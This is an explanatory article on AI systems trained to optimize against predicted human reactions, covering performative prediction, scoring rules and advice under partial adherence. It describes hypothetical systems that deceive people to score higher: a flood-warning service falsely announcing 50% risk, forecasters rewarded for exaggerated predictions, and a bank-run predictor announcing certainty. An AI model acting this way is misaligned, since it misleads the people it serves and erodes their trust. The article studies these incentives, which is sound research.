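# AI systems optimized against a model of how people will react to them

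## What it means to optimize over human reactions

Some AI systems choose what to say or show by predicting how people will respond. A video platform ranks clips by the chance that a viewer will click on them, and companies train chatbots to produce answers that people rate highly. Human behaviour then becomes one of the things the system optimizes over. Each choice depends on a response model, which is the system's prediction, learned or assumed, of what people will do after seeing each possible output.

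In a hypothetical river town, the operators of an automated flood-warning service score it by the number of households that evacuate. Past warnings have shown that households leave only if the service announces a risk of 50% or more. One day the true chance of a flood is 30%. Announcing 30% would score zero because nobody would leave, so the service falsely announces 50%, and the town evacuates.

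No flood comes on seven out of ten such days, though households that believed the forecast would have expected only five days without one. After several false alarms they trust the forecasts less, and they now leave only if the announced risk is at least 70%. The service still assumes the old threshold and announces 50% again, and this time no one moves. Honest warnings also become less effective. When the true risk is 60%, announcing it would once have emptied the town, but now everyone stays home.

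The example contains two failures. First, the service misled people by choosing the stated number for its effect on their actions rather than its accuracy, which the literature would call strategic framing. Second, it relied on an assumption about people that was no longer true, which is known as misspecification. Either failure can occur alone. A service that tracked the new threshold perfectly would announce 70% and get the town to evacuate, but it would mislead people more than before. A service that always announced the true risk, but planned its buses on the belief that people leave at 30%, would deceive nobody but would still fail because that belief is out of date.

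Most of these ideas also appear in research on disaster warnings. Agencies have traditionally judged warning systems by how quickly and widely alerts go out. Alerts do not guarantee that people protect themselves, so *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026) argues for judging the systems by outcomes, which is close to scoring them on evacuations. The threshold rule appears in *VigiFlood* (2020), a computer simulation in which each resident compares a subjective estimate of the risk with a personal limit. Residents in the simulation who remember many false alerts neglect the official warning.

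The jump from 50% to 70% is probably the least realistic part. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023), 2,000 UK residents played ten rounds, each representing a season. Players held 500 points, which an extreme season would wipe out, and after seeing a forecast they stated how much they would pay for protection. One group saw inflated forecasts, which gave a risk between 60 and 85% whenever the true risk was between 15 and 40%. In the tenth season everyone saw accurate forecasts. The misled players still responded to warnings but discounted them a little. Among players who received a warning that season, the misled group offered 305 points on average and the control group 330, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations.

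Researchers disagree about even the direction of the effect outside the laboratory. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) drew on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's false alarm rate for tornado warnings did not predict whether its residents took protective action. Other tornado studies, reviewed by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, found weaker responses after many false alarms. The designer of a flood service therefore could not take the correct response model from existing research.

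Taking future reactions into account would not necessarily stop the exaggeration either. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* analyses a public agency that weighs the response it gets today against its reputation for accuracy, which affects future responses. In the mathematical solution, the agency sometimes exaggerates the threat when its reputation is high and plays it down when its reputation is low. It discloses everything it knows only when its reputation is between those levels.

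### Three places where a reaction can enter

People can change the outcome a system predicts by acting on the prediction. This is called performative prediction. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy it described. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two other examples. A platform that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a traffic service reports that a road is empty, drivers take it and it fills up.

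*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a bank whose software rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank then charges the applicant more interest, which helps to cause the default. Similarly, a forecast that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. In both cases the prediction looks correct in the records afterwards, so checking the software against its own results reveals no error. A model can even be performatively stable, meaning that it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a model can predict well by learning how people behave or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

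In the flood example, the announcement doesn't affect the river, but reactions still matter because the household decides whether to follow the advice. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) models this as a game. An authority receives a signal about whether a threat exists and decides whether to order an evacuation. The evacuee updates their beliefs based on the order, then stays or leaves. The best advice can depend on the adherence level, which is the probability that a person follows a recommendation instead of doing what they would have done anyway. Suppose one exercise plan would give a patient 10 units of benefit but only 40% of patients would follow it, while an easier plan would give 7 units and 80% would follow it. If patients who ignore the plan gain nothing, the first plan yields 4 units on average and the second 5.6. An adviser can therefore take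 human reactions into account by recommending the easier plan, without misleading anyone.

Finally, a developer can make the reaction itself the reward. Clicks, ratings and expressions of approval are easy to record, and a system can be instructed to collect as many as possible. *Agentic AI* (2026) recounts one explanation of why platforms moved from counting clicks to counting watch time: clicks rewarded misleading thumbnails and titles, and watch time was a more reliable sign that viewers found a video worth finishing. But a more reliable measure can still be unsafe to maximize. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a recommender built to maximize engagement might do best by nudging people into a long series, which they keep watching because of the hours they have already put in.

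The exercise adviser is meant to get patients to comply for the sake of their health, so compliance with a useless plan would count for nothing. But a system rewarded only for clicks gains as much from a click on a false headline as from any other. The flood service is in the same position because its operators count only evacuations.

### The machine-learning vocabulary

An objective is the quantity that a system's developers set it to maximize or minimize. A policy is the rule the system uses to pick an action in each situation, often by assigning a probability to every available action. Reinforcement learning is a way of finding a good policy by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy to get more reward.

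*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random, but over many attempts it settles on a sensible rule, such as heating when the room is below 70°F.

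The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities with which one state follows another, given the action taken. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history. The usual aim is to maximize the expected value of

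r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

When the system acts on a person instead of a room, the state includes what the person believes and wants, the actions are the things the system can show, and the transition probabilities describe how each action changes the person. A policy that maximizes the total reward over time may do well by first moving the person into a state where rewards come easily. An objective has an influence incentive if the system scores higher by changing someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. The objective's time horizon matters. As Carroll and colleagues observe, no recommender can get a user addicted in a single step, but over many steps a sufficiently capable one could try.

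A recommender system selects items for a user from a large collection of videos, products or posts. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the basic method as estimating how likely the user is to engage with each item and showing those with the highest scores. Such a system contains an explicit model of the user's reactions. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the feed of the social network X estimates the probability of 15 reactions to every post, from likes and replies to blocks and reports, and combines them into one weighted score. This assumes that behaviour reveals what people want. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) calls the assumption imperfect, because behavioural signals gathered in bulk mostly capture quick, emotional reactions and only weakly indicate what people would choose on reflection.

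A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write replies. Chatbots are language models with further training, much of which uses human feedback. Lambert describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between alternative answers and use them to train a reward model, a second program that estimates how much people would like a given answer. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

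A reward model is therefore also a response model. It predicts approval, and people can approve of a wrong answer. In the standard form of this training, each prompt comes from a fixed collection, and the trained model's answer does not affect the next prompt, so the objective does not reward changing a user over weeks of conversation. It still rewards whatever pleases the rater within one answer, including flattery and false confidence if raters like them. Developers can also treat a conversation of many turns as one long episode, which restores the incentive to change the user over the course of the conversation.

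### Why anticipating reactions is often right

A good teacher can predict which explanations will confuse a class. Doctors choose words that a frightened patient will remember, and highway engineers place warning signs far enough before a bend for drivers to brake. In disaster work, anticipating how people will react is close to a professional duty. Anticipation Hub's *Warnings as Social Processes* advises that any warning should begin with the people who will use it and be tailored to them. Sometimes people predict an outcome in order to change it. Fybish and Susnjak mention forecasts of illness, which doctors hope to prove wrong by acting in time.

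Changing what people believe is not a fault in a system either, since a good news recommender does it every day. Other cases are harder to judge. Suppose an engineer knows that drivers take bends ten kilometres an hour faster than the posted advice, and so posts a speed ten lower than the bend requires. The engineer has done what the flood service did, on a smaller scale and for the drivers' own safety, and many people would not object.

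The flood service can offer the same kind of defence. If a flood would be a hundred times as bad for a household as a needless night away, leaving is worthwhile at any risk above 1%, and the households' threshold of 50% is a mistake. The false announcement then got them to do what they would have chosen if they had understood the danger better. The reply is that the households never had the chance to make that judgment, and that the service made its later warnings less credible for the sake of one evacuation. Whether the defence succeeds depends largely on whether honest wording would have worked. The service could have announced three chances in ten and added, if it was true, that the only road out floods first. That wording is also chosen for its effect, but it leaves people better informed.

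Some authors expect candour to hold up better over time. *Diagnostic tool or screening programme?*, on mass COVID-19 testing, recommends telling people that they may be isolating without being infected, both to respect their autonomy and because officials may have to ask them again. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* suggests presenting volcano alerts as signs of raised risk, arguing that compliance erodes most when people take each alert as a yes-or-no prediction that keeps failing. Neither work shows that candour would have emptied the town on the first day, and a service scored on that day alone has no reason to try it. Where acceptable anticipation ends depends partly on how manipulation is defined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it by the target's lack of full awareness or understanding, which would cover the 50% announcement even if every household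 were glad of it afterwards, whereas a definition that required harm might not.

### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical theory can establish exactly what follows from a set of assumptions about people, but not whether people fit those assumptions. Researchers can use definitions of manipulation to recognise it, but not to determine how often it happens. In a simulation, they can run the same user with and without the recommender, which is impossible with a living person, but the simulated user behaves however they programmed it to. Experiments measure real behaviour. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues controlled who saw the inflated forecasts, so they could attribute the lower offers to those forecasts, whereas a comparison between towns would have mixed in other differences, such as income and background risk. However, their participants had at most five pounds at stake and spent about ten minutes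 on the task. Tests of language models can cover thousands of prompts and show how a model's wording changes with the listener it is given, but usually nobody acts on the advice, so researchers can only guess at its effect on behaviour. Deployed systems have real users with something to lose, but outsiders can rarely study these systems closely because they need the owner's permission. Carroll and colleagues note that owners seldom grant it for research that might embarrass them. Outsiders can seldom use what they observe without permission to separate the system's influence from everything else in users' lives.

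## Theory of predictions that change what they predict

### Whether a published forecast can come true

Morgenstern concluded that the economic forecasting of his day was hopeless because forecasts can change the economy. Three scholars later replied by asking whether a forecaster could find a number that would still be right after people had read it and reacted. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) considered forecasts of prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon considered forecasts of elections in an article published the same year.

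Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to support the underdog, so the candidate loses half a point for every point the forecast is above 50%. If a pollster publishes 60%, the candidate gets 55%. If the pollster publishes 55%, the candidate gets 57.5%. But if the pollster publishes 56.7%, the candidate loses 3.3 points and gets 56.7%, so the forecast is correct.

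Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simple general argument that a published forecast can match the outcome it leads to. Let R(p) be the outcome when the forecaster publishes p, with both numbers between 0 and 1. The outcome cannot be below the forecast at p = 0 or above it at p = 1. If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then R(p) = p for at least one p from 0 to 1. Such a point is called a fixed point.

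But the forecaster has to know R to find that point, and Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. A pollster who thought that each point took only a quarter of a point off the candidate's result would publish 58%, and the candidate would get 56%. The existence proof does not help a forecaster who has R wrong in this way.

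In Palacio-Vera's own model, the forecaster needs to know less. Some people are "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam. Others are "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. People revise their expectations after each error. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe the public one. When nearly everyone is a tracker, a fully believed forecast can make itself true, and the forecaster's main problem is credibility.

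In other cases, no correct forecast exists. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) showed that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Abrupt changes in how people react to a forecast can also make a correct one impossible. For example, suppose a school tutors any pupil whose forecast chance of graduating is below 50%, and one pupil would graduate with probability 70% if tutored and 40% if not. Any forecast below 50% is too low because it leads to tutoring, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high because it doesn't.

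### Stable and optimal models

Modern systems make millions of separate predictions, and their developers retrain them on the results. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues adapted the old question to this setting in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss, the model's penalty on a data point z. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. They replace it with a distribution map D, where D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once model θ is in use.

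The map can cover changes in people's characteristics as well as in outcomes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a family that buys more books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success.

A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

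PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ)

The parameter θ appears twice, because it determines both the predictions and the behaviour against which the developer checks them. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all, whereas a performatively stable one need only be the best fit to its own data. Developers who keep retraining on the latest data are looking for a stable model, whether or not they think of it that way. Each round chooses

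θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θₜ)

and if the process stops changing, it has reached a stable point.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with biased coins. Each coin carries a visible mark X, equal to +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX, while the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the base effect of the mark and ε is the strength of the feedback from forecast to outcome. The coins could stand for two groups of viewers on a video platform that shows a video more prominently when it expects someone to watch.

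Let μ and ε both be 0.2. Without feedback, a coin marked +1 would land heads 70% of the time, so training on data collected before deployment gives θ = 0.2. Once that model is in use, its forecast of 70% raises the true frequency to 74%. Retraining on the new data gives θ = 0.24, which raises the frequency to 74.8%, and the next round gives θ = 0.248. The sequence approaches μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the model's forecast of 75% matches the true frequency of heads.

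The optimum is elsewhere, at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333, because the loss in this example, squared error, has two parts. If the true frequency is q and the forecast is p, the average loss is q(1 − q) + (q − p)². The first term measures how unpredictable the coin is, and it shrinks as q moves away from 50%. The second is the penalty for a wrong forecast.

| Model | Forecast for +1 coins | True frequency | Unpredictability | Penalty for wrong forecast | Total error |
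|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning (θ = 0.2) | 70% | 74% | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.1940 |
| Stable (θ = 0.25) | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal (θ = 0.333) | 83% | 77% | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model has the lowest error of the three, even though its forecast is off by more than six percentage points. The exaggerated forecast makes the coins more predictable, which lowers the error by more than the inaccuracy raises it. The coins marked −1 move the same distance the other way.

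Hardt and Mendler-Dünner measure learning by a model's loss on the existing data, and steering by the change in that loss when deploying the model alters the data. For example, if the optimal model replaces the stable one, its error on the stable model's data is 0.1944, higher than the stable model's 0.1875. After deployment, behaviour shifts and the optimal model's error falls by 0.0111 to 0.1833, which is lower than the stable model's.

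Minimizing performative risk therefore creates an incentive to influence people. Retraining on past data does not reward influence directly, because each round takes the latest data as given. But a stable model can still influence people. In the example, it has moved the frequency of heads from 70% to 75%, and its forecasts are accurate for the new frequency.

### Where retraining leads

Retraining does not always converge, but Perdomo and colleagues found a condition under which it does, based on how strongly people react. They call a distribution map ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by some distance moves the data by at most ε times that distance. They measure this movement by the earth mover's distance. If two distributions are pictured as piles of soil, this is the smallest average distance one would have to carry the soil to turn one pile into the other.

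Two properties of the loss also matter. One, γ, is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values. The other, β, limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. In the coin example this factor is 0.2, so the distance from the stable point falls from 0.05 to 0.01 and then to 0.002. If reactions are too strong, each update can disturb the data by more than it corrects, and retraining may never settle.

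Perdomo and colleagues also proved that, for suitable losses, stable and optimal models lie within a certain distance of each other. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that this distance can be too large for the result to be useful to developers, and constructed a case in which retraining converges to the worst model available.

In a one-dimensional version of their case, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, every data point equals 0.8θ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2, where z is the data point and lower is better. If the developer starts at θ = 1, the data equal 0.8 and the loss is −0.3. On those data, θ = 0.8 would have a lower loss of −0.32, so the developer switches to it. The data then move to 0.64, and the loss rises to −0.192. Each retraining lowers the loss on the current data but raises it once the data respond. The process converges to θ = 0, where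 the loss is 0, the highest possible. In general, this can happen when ε is between γ/2β and γ/β, where convergence is still guaranteed.

"Worst" means worst by the system's own loss. In this example, the loss is lowest when the model pushes the data as far as it can in either direction, and retraining ends at the point where the model doesn't push the data at all. The loss doesn't measure whether the people behind the data would prefer that point.

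Miller and colleagues concluded that developers who want low performative risk must anticipate reactions instead of retraining until the model stops changing. In their proposed two-stage method, the developer first estimates how people respond to different models, then picks the model that would do best if the estimate were true. The first stage produces an explicit response model, and any mistake in that model carries over into the second stage. The developer may not notice the mistake. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a developer can check whether a model is stable using only the data it produced, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how every alternative would have performed after deployment.

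### Accurate forecasts that explain nothing

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who is allowed to randomize can make accurate forecasts efficiently, even in cases like the school with the tutoring threshold, where accurate forecasting seemed impossible. The proof covers cases where forecasts affect outcomes but not people's recorded characteristics, and it holds however abruptly people react.

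The method starts with an algorithm that makes forecasts one at a time and adjusts them to cancel its past errors. Such algorithms work even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, so they can also handle people who react to the forecasts. After n rounds, the forecaster keeps all the forecasting rules the algorithm used and picks one at random for each new person. The errors on a chosen set of checks shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The checks can include whether the forecasts are right on average within particular groups.

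At the school, the forecaster could announce just under 50%, say 49.9%, for a third of pupils like the one described and exactly 50% for the rest. The first group would then graduate at a rate of 70% and the second at 40%, which averages 50%, as forecast. The forecasts would be accurate on average, but anyone who separated the two groups would find both forecasts badly wrong. In cases like this, Perdomo's guarantee applies only to checks that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike.

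Perdomo then shows that such accuracy can be of little use. In his example, people do almost exactly what the forecast predicts. The true probability is one percentage point higher than the forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point lower when it is above 50%. The only accurate forecasts stay close to 50%, where the squared error is 0.25, the same as for predicting a fair coin toss. A forecast of 0% would lead to a true probability of 1%, and a forecast of 100% to one of 99%, so either would have a squared error of only 0.01.

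Perdomo sees this as a reason to look beyond accuracy and use the power to shape outcomes. This also shows why low error is a poor guide to using that power. If the outcome were graduation, predicting that every pupil would fail would score as well as predicting that every pupil would succeed.

Shaping outcomes can also make it harder for a developer to judge how well a model will work on new people. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, studied what can be learned about a wider population from a model trained on a sample of it when both groups react to the model. In the worst case, the sample makes the predictions come true and the wider population does the opposite. For example, a navigation company might test its app on San Francisco drivers who follow it faithfully, then release it to drivers across the Bay Area who do the reverse. The test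 results would look excellent but would not show how well the app works across the Bay Area.

Rodemann and colleagues derived upper limits on how much worse a model can perform on the population than on its sample. These limits generally rise with the share of people in the sample who change in response to predictions, so a developer can safely conclude less from a group it has changed more. They illustrated this with the records of 60,147 German residents who lost their jobs in 2012. Job centres can use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and the training can make those predictions false.

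Within 14 days, at least one recorded characteristic had changed for 1,816 people, about 3% of the sample. With 95% confidence, the model's error on the population would exceed its error on the sample by at most 0.3, on a scale where guessing 50% for everyone gives an error of 0.69. Reactions accounted for 0.29 of that limit and the finite size of the sample for 0.01. The limit is a worst case, and the actual gap could be much smaller. The records did not show which changes predictions had caused, so the calculation treats them all as reactions.

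To get the strongest guarantee, a developer should release the model trained before anyone reacted, and use the later, distorted samples only to estimate how many people will react.

### Paying a forecaster for accuracy

Economists and statisticians have long used scoring rules to reward forecasters. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters can maximize their expected score only by reporting their true beliefs. Squared error is strictly proper when its sign is reversed so that higher is better. This guarantee assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. In the coin example, where it does, a forecaster rewarded for low squared error would report 83% while knowing that the true figure would be 77%.

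Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) found in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are reactions to a prediction under which the best-scoring report is dishonest, even when exactly one honest report exists. They also found that under fairly mild assumptions about how reactions vary, the best-scoring report is almost never honest.

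A small calculation with the coin shows why. Suppose the honest report is 75% but the forecaster says 76%, which raises the true frequency to 75.2%. The penalty for being wrong by 0.8 points is 0.000064, but the benefit from the fall in unpredictability is about 0.001, some 16 times as much. Near an honest report, the penalty for a small lie grows with the square of its size, while the benefit grows in direct proportion. The forecaster can therefore gain from a small lie except in special cases, such as when the honest report is exactly 50% or people don't react.

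Sometimes a predictor can choose among several honest predictions, and that choice matters more than the size of any lie. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on the prediction. Under the formula they use, a published forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would each match the resulting probability of a run.

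Suppose the newspaper rewards the system with the quadratic scoring rule, a rescaled version of squared error. The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% each have an expected score of 0.82. A forecast of 100% makes a run 94.6% likely and has an expected score of 0.892, the highest available. A system that maximized this score would announce that a bank run was certain, and the announcement would largely cause the run.

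To see how large such errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 1,000 random reaction patterns for forecasts over five possible outcomes. In the 948 runs that finished, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast's list of probabilities and the true one was 0.10, and in half of them it was below 0.076. The simulated reactions were random and linear, so these figures give a rough idea of scale and don't describe any real audience.

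It is less obvious that AI systems would maximize their scores in this way, because standard training uses past data that a model's answers can no longer affect. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists several ways this could still happen. A model might choose its prediction by searching for the one with the highest expected score. Developers or the market might keep the models that turned out most accurate, including those that were accurate because they influenced events. A model trained only on historical data might behave differently once deployed where its predictions have effects. Hudson presents these as possibilities and gives no evidence of how likely they are.

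### Attempts to restore honesty

When a forecast has only two possible outcomes and there is a known limit on how strongly people react to it, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a scoring rule that keeps the best report as close to the truth as they like. But they proved that any such rule must reward accuracy very unevenly across probabilities. A human forecaster might stand to gain millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%, and a model trained with such a rule might learn little about probabilities near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

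Another approach is to stop rewarding the forecast for its effect. The trainer holds the audience's latest reaction fixed, finds the most accurate forecast for it, observes the new reaction and repeats. This is again a form of retraining, and wherever it settles, the forecast matches the probability that results from publishing it. In the bank example, a process that began with a forecast of 20% would drift down to 10%, while one that began at 70% would drift up to 90%. In one of these outcomes the bank probably fails. Training doesn't reward the system for reaching one outcome over the other, so the system has no incentive to cause a run, though its forecast could still cause one.

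In Hudson's remedy, a decision maker choosing among several actions asks what would happen under each one, rather than what will happen. A forecast that assumes a particular action can no longer affect the outcome by changing which action the decision maker takes. But the forecaster can still influence the choice by lying about the alternatives.

Hudson takes an example from Othman and Sandholm in which a decision maker chooses between two actions, one with a 50% chance of a good outcome and the other with a 25% chance. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes the better action and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If the forecaster falsely puts the better action's chance at 20%, the decision maker takes the worse one, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected score rises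 to −0.56.

Hudson adds a second forecaster and rewards each one by the difference between its own score and its rival's. Making the world more predictable raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains from it. The decision maker judges each action by the more favourable of its two forecasts. If both forecasters tell the lie about the better action, each gets a reward of zero. If one of them switches to the truth, the decision maker takes the better action, and the honest forecaster outscores its rival by 0.22 on average.

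In an equilibrium of this game, no forecaster could do better by changing only its own report. Hudson proved that with two or more forecasters, every equilibrium leads to the best action and an honest forecast for that action. In a small simulated environment, training on the competitive score also removed manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned, and did so faster than removing the incentive for that behaviour.

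The main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Real forecasters differ in what they know, so a decision maker who always believes the more optimistic one could be misled by its mistakes. The scheme also needs someone who can list the available actions and choose one. No one can do this for a bank's depositors, because thousands of them decide separately how to react to a forecast of a run.

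### What the mathematics takes for granted

In the basic theory, the distribution map never changes. Perdomo and colleagues state that deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same data. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this in terms of memory, with people responding to each model as though it were the first. The households in the river town would break this assumption, because after several false alarms they needed a higher announced risk before they would respond. Some later work, including that of Rodemann and colleagues, lets the next reaction depend on the current state of the population as well as on the model, but the rule for how it depends on them stays fixed.

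The theory also doesn't specify how people's behavior changes in response to a given model. Perdomo and colleagues tested their results on a real dataset, but they had to invent the way people would respond. Researchers who build simulated recommenders that shift their own data have to do the same. How far an actual company can move its users is an empirical question, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss as "performative power".

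The framework also does not distinguish between helping people and wronging them. In the coin example, the forecast of 83% counts as better than the true forecast of 75% because its error is lower, and the calculation leaves out the fact that someone was misled. The calculation would be the same for a clinic that exaggerated a patient's chance of recovery to encourage exercise and a platform that exaggerated a viewer's interest to sell advertising.

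Fybish and Susnjak describe a debate, discussed by the philosopher Khosrowi, about how developers should handle predictions that change what they predict. On the "appraisal" view, this influence can be good, and developers should judge predictions partly by their effects. On the "mitigation" view, developers should predict people's reactions and adjust the model to counteract them. Khosrowi finds neither view satisfactory. If developers let their values shape forecasts, people may stop trusting the forecasts, but if developers try to cancel every effect, they may also lose the benefits.

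A developer can build a preferred outcome into the loss. Perdomo notes that the loss could reward the model whenever a chosen event occurs, in which case the forecast need not be accurate. The mathematics is the same whether the event is a recovery or a purchase.

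## Theory of advice that people may not follow

A doctor can be right about a medicine and still leave a patient worse off by recommending it, if the patient follows half of the advice and then returns to old habits. An adviser who expects this can recommend something else or misstate the facts just enough to offset the patient's doubts. Either way, the adviser relies on a model of how the patient will respond, and the theory shows what happens when that model is wrong.

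### Planning for partial compliance

Software that recommends decisions usually works out the best sequence of actions on the assumption that people will carry it out. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, dropped that assumption. In their model a person already has a habitual policy, such as a hospital's current standard of care, and an algorithm recommends a different one. What the person actually does is a mixture:

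policy carried out = α × recommended policy + (1 − α) × habitual policy

Here α is the adherence level, which applies separately at each step. The adviser looks for the recommendation that gives the best mixture. This recommendation may differ from the policy that would be best if people followed it fully.

Suppose a doctor can recommend one of two plans. Under plan A, the patient stops an old medicine and then starts a better one. This gives 10 units of benefit if the patient takes both steps, 0 if the patient never begins, and 10 units of harm if the patient stops the old medicine but never starts the new one. Plan B has a single step, taking the old medicine at a better time of day, which gives 4 units of benefit if the patient does it.

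Plan A's value is easiest to find by working backwards. A patient who has stopped the old medicine starts the new one with probability α, so that point is worth 10α − 10(1 − α) = 20α − 10. The patient gets there with probability α, so plan A as a whole is worth α(20α − 10). Plan B is worth 4α. The two plans are equal in value when α is 0.7, and plan A is the better advice only when α is higher.

| Adherence level | Value of advising plan A | Value of advising plan B |
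|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.25 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 |

A doctor who believes adherence is 0.9 will recommend plan A and expect 7.2 units. If adherence is really 0.6, the patients get 1.2 on average, half of the 2.4 that plan B would have given them. If adherence is below 0.5, recommending plan A is worse than saying nothing.

Rare lapses can be enough to ruin advice designed for full compliance. If the loss from stopping midway is 10,000 units instead of 10, Plan A is still the best choice for anyone certain to finish it. But patients who follow each step 99% of the time now lose about 89 units on average, because just under 1% of them end up with no medicine at all. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet proved more generally that, for any adherence level below 100% and any size of loss, there is a decision problem in which the advice that is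 best under full compliance does worse than the person's old habits by at least that much. The proof constructs such a problem, so it doesn't show how often these losses occur.

In the paper's example, a new treatment is slightly better than the usual one, but doctors habitually make the wrong next decision once a patient is on it. Habit alone scores 0.50 and full compliance scores 0.55, but a doctor who follows the advice half the time scores only 0.275. If one number is changed so that the doctor's habitual next decision is better than the one the algorithm recommends, following the advice half the time scores 0.775, higher than either habit alone or full compliance. Partial compliance can do better than both only if neither the habit nor the algorithm's policy was the best available, for instance because the algorithm's designers had left something out.

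Grand-Clément and Pauphilet find the best advice for a given adherence level α by assuming that the person takes the recommended action with probability α and the habitual one otherwise. This gives an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve. The resulting advice never does worse than habit, since the adviser can always recommend the habit itself. The best advice changes only at certain thresholds, such as 0.7 in the medicine example, so a rough estimate of adherence is often enough. Only a large error in the estimate loses much value, because the plans on either side of a threshold are worth nearly the same close to it.

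They also simulated two textbook problems. The first is deciding when to repair a machine that wears out. If the operator's habit is never to repair it, advice designed for full compliance can earn up to 13.34% less than advice adapted to the true adherence level. If the operator's habit is to repair the machine once it breaks, the largest loss is about 4%. The second is choosing a drug dose for a patient whose health may decline. The largest loss is 6.5% when the habit is always to give a low dose, and close to zero when it is always to give a high one. The adviser needs to know what people do when they ignore the advice, as well as how often they ignore it.

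In some settings, the adherence level doesn't affect which advice is best. If a doctor sees a series of unrelated patients and makes one decision about each, partial adherence reduces the benefit of every option by the same proportion, so the best option stays the best. In the exercise example, adherence depended on the plan, and the adviser chose the easier plan because more patients would follow it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet allow for this dependence in an extension where people are more likely to accept advice close to what they already do. *Policy Learning with Observational Data*, a 2026 paper on hepatitis C treatment, similarly replaces the assumption of perfect adherence with a prediction of how well each patient would keep to each treatment.

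### Getting the adherence level wrong

An adviser rarely knows the exact adherence level. In one field experiment that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite, merchants overrode 71% of a tool's recommendations, a figure its designers could hardly have predicted. If the adviser knows only a range, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest choosing the advice with the best worst-case result over that range. They proved that this is the same advice that is best for the lowest adherence level in the range, so the adviser needs only a reliable lower limit.

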